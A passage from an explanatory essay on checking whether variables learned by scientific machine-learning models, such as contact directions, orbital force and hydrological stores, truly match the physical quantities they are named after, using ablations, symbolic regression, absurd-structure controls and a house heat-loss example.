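Doubling R in the house equation halves the calculated heat loss only because the modeller wrote the equation that way. This test can't fail, so passing it is no evidence that R is named correctly. Changing a variable is a useful test when training, rather than the modeller, has determined what the variable does. For example, if a direction in a video model's activity is correctly named "velocity", raising it by the equivalent of 1 metre per second should move the predicted object 1 metre further after one second and 2 metres further after two, without changing its colour.

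Liu and Chen (2026) carried out a simpler version of this test in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*. They trained three kinds of small network, with three random seeds each, on simulated scenes in which two objects moved freely, collided or passed out of sight. Each network received eight frames of data on the objects and predicted the next eight. In all nine networks, a probe could identify the type of event from the network's activity essentially without error.

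To test whether the networks used such information, Liu and Chen looked for directions associated with contact and with object permanence, the fact that a hidden object continues to exist. They removed one direction at a time from the networks' activity and measured how much the error in the predicted positions rose. As controls, they also removed random directions and directions based on shuffled labels. The table gives the average rise in thousandths of their error unit. The control figures are calculated from the differences they report.

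| Removed from the activity | Error during collisions | Error while an object is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for contact or object permanence | 3.17 | 7.11 |
| One random direction | 1.35 | 8.45 |
| Random subspace | 1.77 | 4.82 |
| Direction from shuffled labels | 1.23 | 1.22 |

Removing the contact direction increased the error during collisions more than any of the controls did, which is fairly good evidence that the networks use it. Removing the object-permanence direction also increased the error in all nine networks, which would have looked like the stronger result without the controls, but removing a random direction increased it even more. Liu and Chen therefore describe the evidence for object permanence as mixed.

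Even the result for contact doesn't show that the direction acts as contact does in physics. If a network no longer represents contact, the predicted objects should pass straight through each other. The error would rise then, but it would also rise if the objects swerved at random, so somebody would have to examine the predicted paths to tell the difference.

The test also doesn't show how the variable gets its value, and neither does correcting a concept score by hand. A variable can affect the predictions exactly as velocity should and still not match how fast the object in the video is moving.

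### A network that predicts orbits without a law of gravity

When a network has no named variable to change, researchers can train it further to output the quantity and examine how its outputs depend on other quantities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to force.

1. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance.
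2. They trained the network further to output the force on each planet, first with 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system and then with a larger set of 10,000 solar systems.
3. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to express the predicted strength of the force in terms of the true masses and distances.
4. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems.

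Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample.

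Ambiguous data don't explain the network's failure. Accurate prediction alone would not have shown which law was right, since Yuan and Liu give two laws that produce the same circular orbit. But planets generally follow ellipses with the sun off-centre, which a spring-like pull towards the sun can't produce, so an astronomer could have rejected that law using the same data.

One part of the test was harder than necessary because force is proportional to the planet's mass, and the positions contain very little information about that mass. The simulation left out the pull between planets, and a planet is so much lighter than its sun that a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit. Acceleration, which is force divided by the planet's mass, would have been a fairer choice. The lack of information about mass could explain why the formulas get the masses wrong, but not why three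 of the five leave out distance, which the network can calculate from its inputs.

The extra training also complicates the result because it changes the network. A poor result may mean that the network contained no usable variable for force, or that the training failed to bring it out. Vafa and colleagues therefore also trained the network on 100 artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for very similar ones. Both experiments suggest that the network wasn't using Newton's variables, and neither gives a reason to call anything inside it "force".

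In one test, a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello was trained further to output the whole board. Even when the board it produced was wrong, the legal moves on it often matched those on the true board. The network had apparently kept enough information to predict the next move, so "legal moves" would be a better name for what it represents than "board position".

### Replace the physics with nonsense

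If a model predicts just as well with absurd physics, its accuracy is not evidence that its physics is right. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues built an absurd river model to test for this. In their model, rain first enters the slowest store, which normally represents groundwater, then a somewhat faster one, and finally the soil, from which it flows into the river.

The table gives the median score for predicting river flow across 669 catchments in years the researchers hadn't used for training. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

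| Physical structure | Without a network | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional stores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Absurd order | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None | – | 0.87 |

Without a network, replacing the conventional stores with the absurd ones lowers the score by 0.25. With a network, the same change lowers it by only 0.04, and a single store scores slightly higher than the conventional stores. The absurd hybrid also beat the conventional model run without a network in 60 percent of the catchments. Someone who had tested only the conventional hybrid could easily have taken its score of 0.84 as evidence that water moves through those stores.

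Álvarez Chaves and colleagues found out how the network gets around the absurd structure. In the catchment they examined most closely, it adjusted one parameter so that the slowest store stayed almost constant and had little effect on the flow. It also kept the soil store's capacity close to the amount of water already in it. Under the model's rules, water above the capacity flows out at once, so new water passed straight through. The model therefore behaved roughly like a single store with a delay.

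The network did something similar to the conventional model in the same catchment, leaving the groundwater store practically unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The model's groundwater variable therefore has the right name and units but almost no connection to the predicted river flow. This is visible in a plot of the parameters over time but not in the accuracy score.

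They also measured how much work the network does, using the entropy of its internal activity, which is higher when the activity varies more. In simulations where they knew the true structure, entropy was lowest when they supplied that structure, although versions with wrong structures predicted practically as well. On the real rivers, a network with no physical structure had the lowest entropy in 91 percent of the 671 catchments, and the conventional stores had the lowest in only 8.

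But low entropy alone doesn't justify the names. Among the three hybrids, the absurd one had the lowest median entropy, apparently because its stores were the easiest to bypass. One way to prevent bypassing is to let the network vary fewer parameters. When the network could vary only one, the conventional model improved slightly but didn't reach the accuracy of the full hybrid.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove the names wrong either. The conventional hybrid may still represent soil moisture correctly in many catchments, and its structure may matter more in conditions that were rare in the network's training data. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that hybrids had slightly lower errors than a pure network in the most extreme events and could produce higher flood peaks. Testing whether the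 sensible order of the stores is responsible would require running the absurd hybrid on the same floods.

A large drop would support the structure as a whole, but not every name in it. The benefit might come only from the rule that water can't appear or vanish, which would still hold if the names of two stores were swapped.

An engineer can apply the test to the house model by reversing its heat flow, so that heat moves from the cold side to the warm side. This changes the term −x/20 in the equation to +x/20, where x is the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors. The plain model then wrongly predicts that a cooling house keeps getting warmer. But if the model also contains a network that takes x as input, the network can add −x/10 and restore every prediction, so that model's accuracy was not evidence for its R.

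### Choose the wording and publish the evidence

A report should state separately how well a model reconstructs the recorded data, forecasts future data, recovers the hidden states and identifies the parameters. Only the last two bear directly on whether a learned variable is the physical quantity it is named after. Liu and colleagues distinguish these four tasks, and they found that models with similar reconstruction accuracy could differ substantially in how robust their estimates were.

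For the house, the wording could depend on the evidence as follows. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Checks passed | Permitted wording | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts new data well | "fitted coefficient" | the equation, assumed values, priors and prediction errors |
| Perfect data and the actual data determine the value, and no network can absorb it | "effective resistance", with the conditions | the anchor, the confidence interval, any network's inputs and the weather during the test |
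| The value stays the same in different weather, agrees with an independent measurement and responds correctly to a known change | "thermal resistance" | both measurements in K/kW with their errors, the expected and observed change, and any failed tests |

If the house has a gas boiler of unknown efficiency and the engineer sets η to 1, the resulting R of 5 K/kW is a fitted coefficient. The engineer can still report a range for the prediction that matters to the owner, as van Aalst and colleagues recommend. For an efficiency between 0.6 and 1, loft insulation that saves 40 watts of heat per kelvin would save between 0.8 and 1.3 kW of gas when it is 20 K colder outside than inside. This range may be enough for the owner to decide whether to buy the insulation, even though R remains unknown.

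With an electric radiator and a good record from January, the engineer can report "an effective resistance of 5.6 K/kW in January, with sunlight ignored". The April value is 10 K/kW, so the January value is not yet the thermal resistance.

Suppose the engineer then adds sunlight to the equation and gets 5.1 ± 0.2 K/kW in both months. A steady-state test in overcast weather gives 5.0 ± 0.2. After the loft is insulated, the fitted value rises to 6.2, close to the expected 6.25. The engineer can now call R the thermal resistance of the house. Calling it the thermal resistance of the walls would still be wrong, because R also depends on heat loss through the windows, floor and roof.
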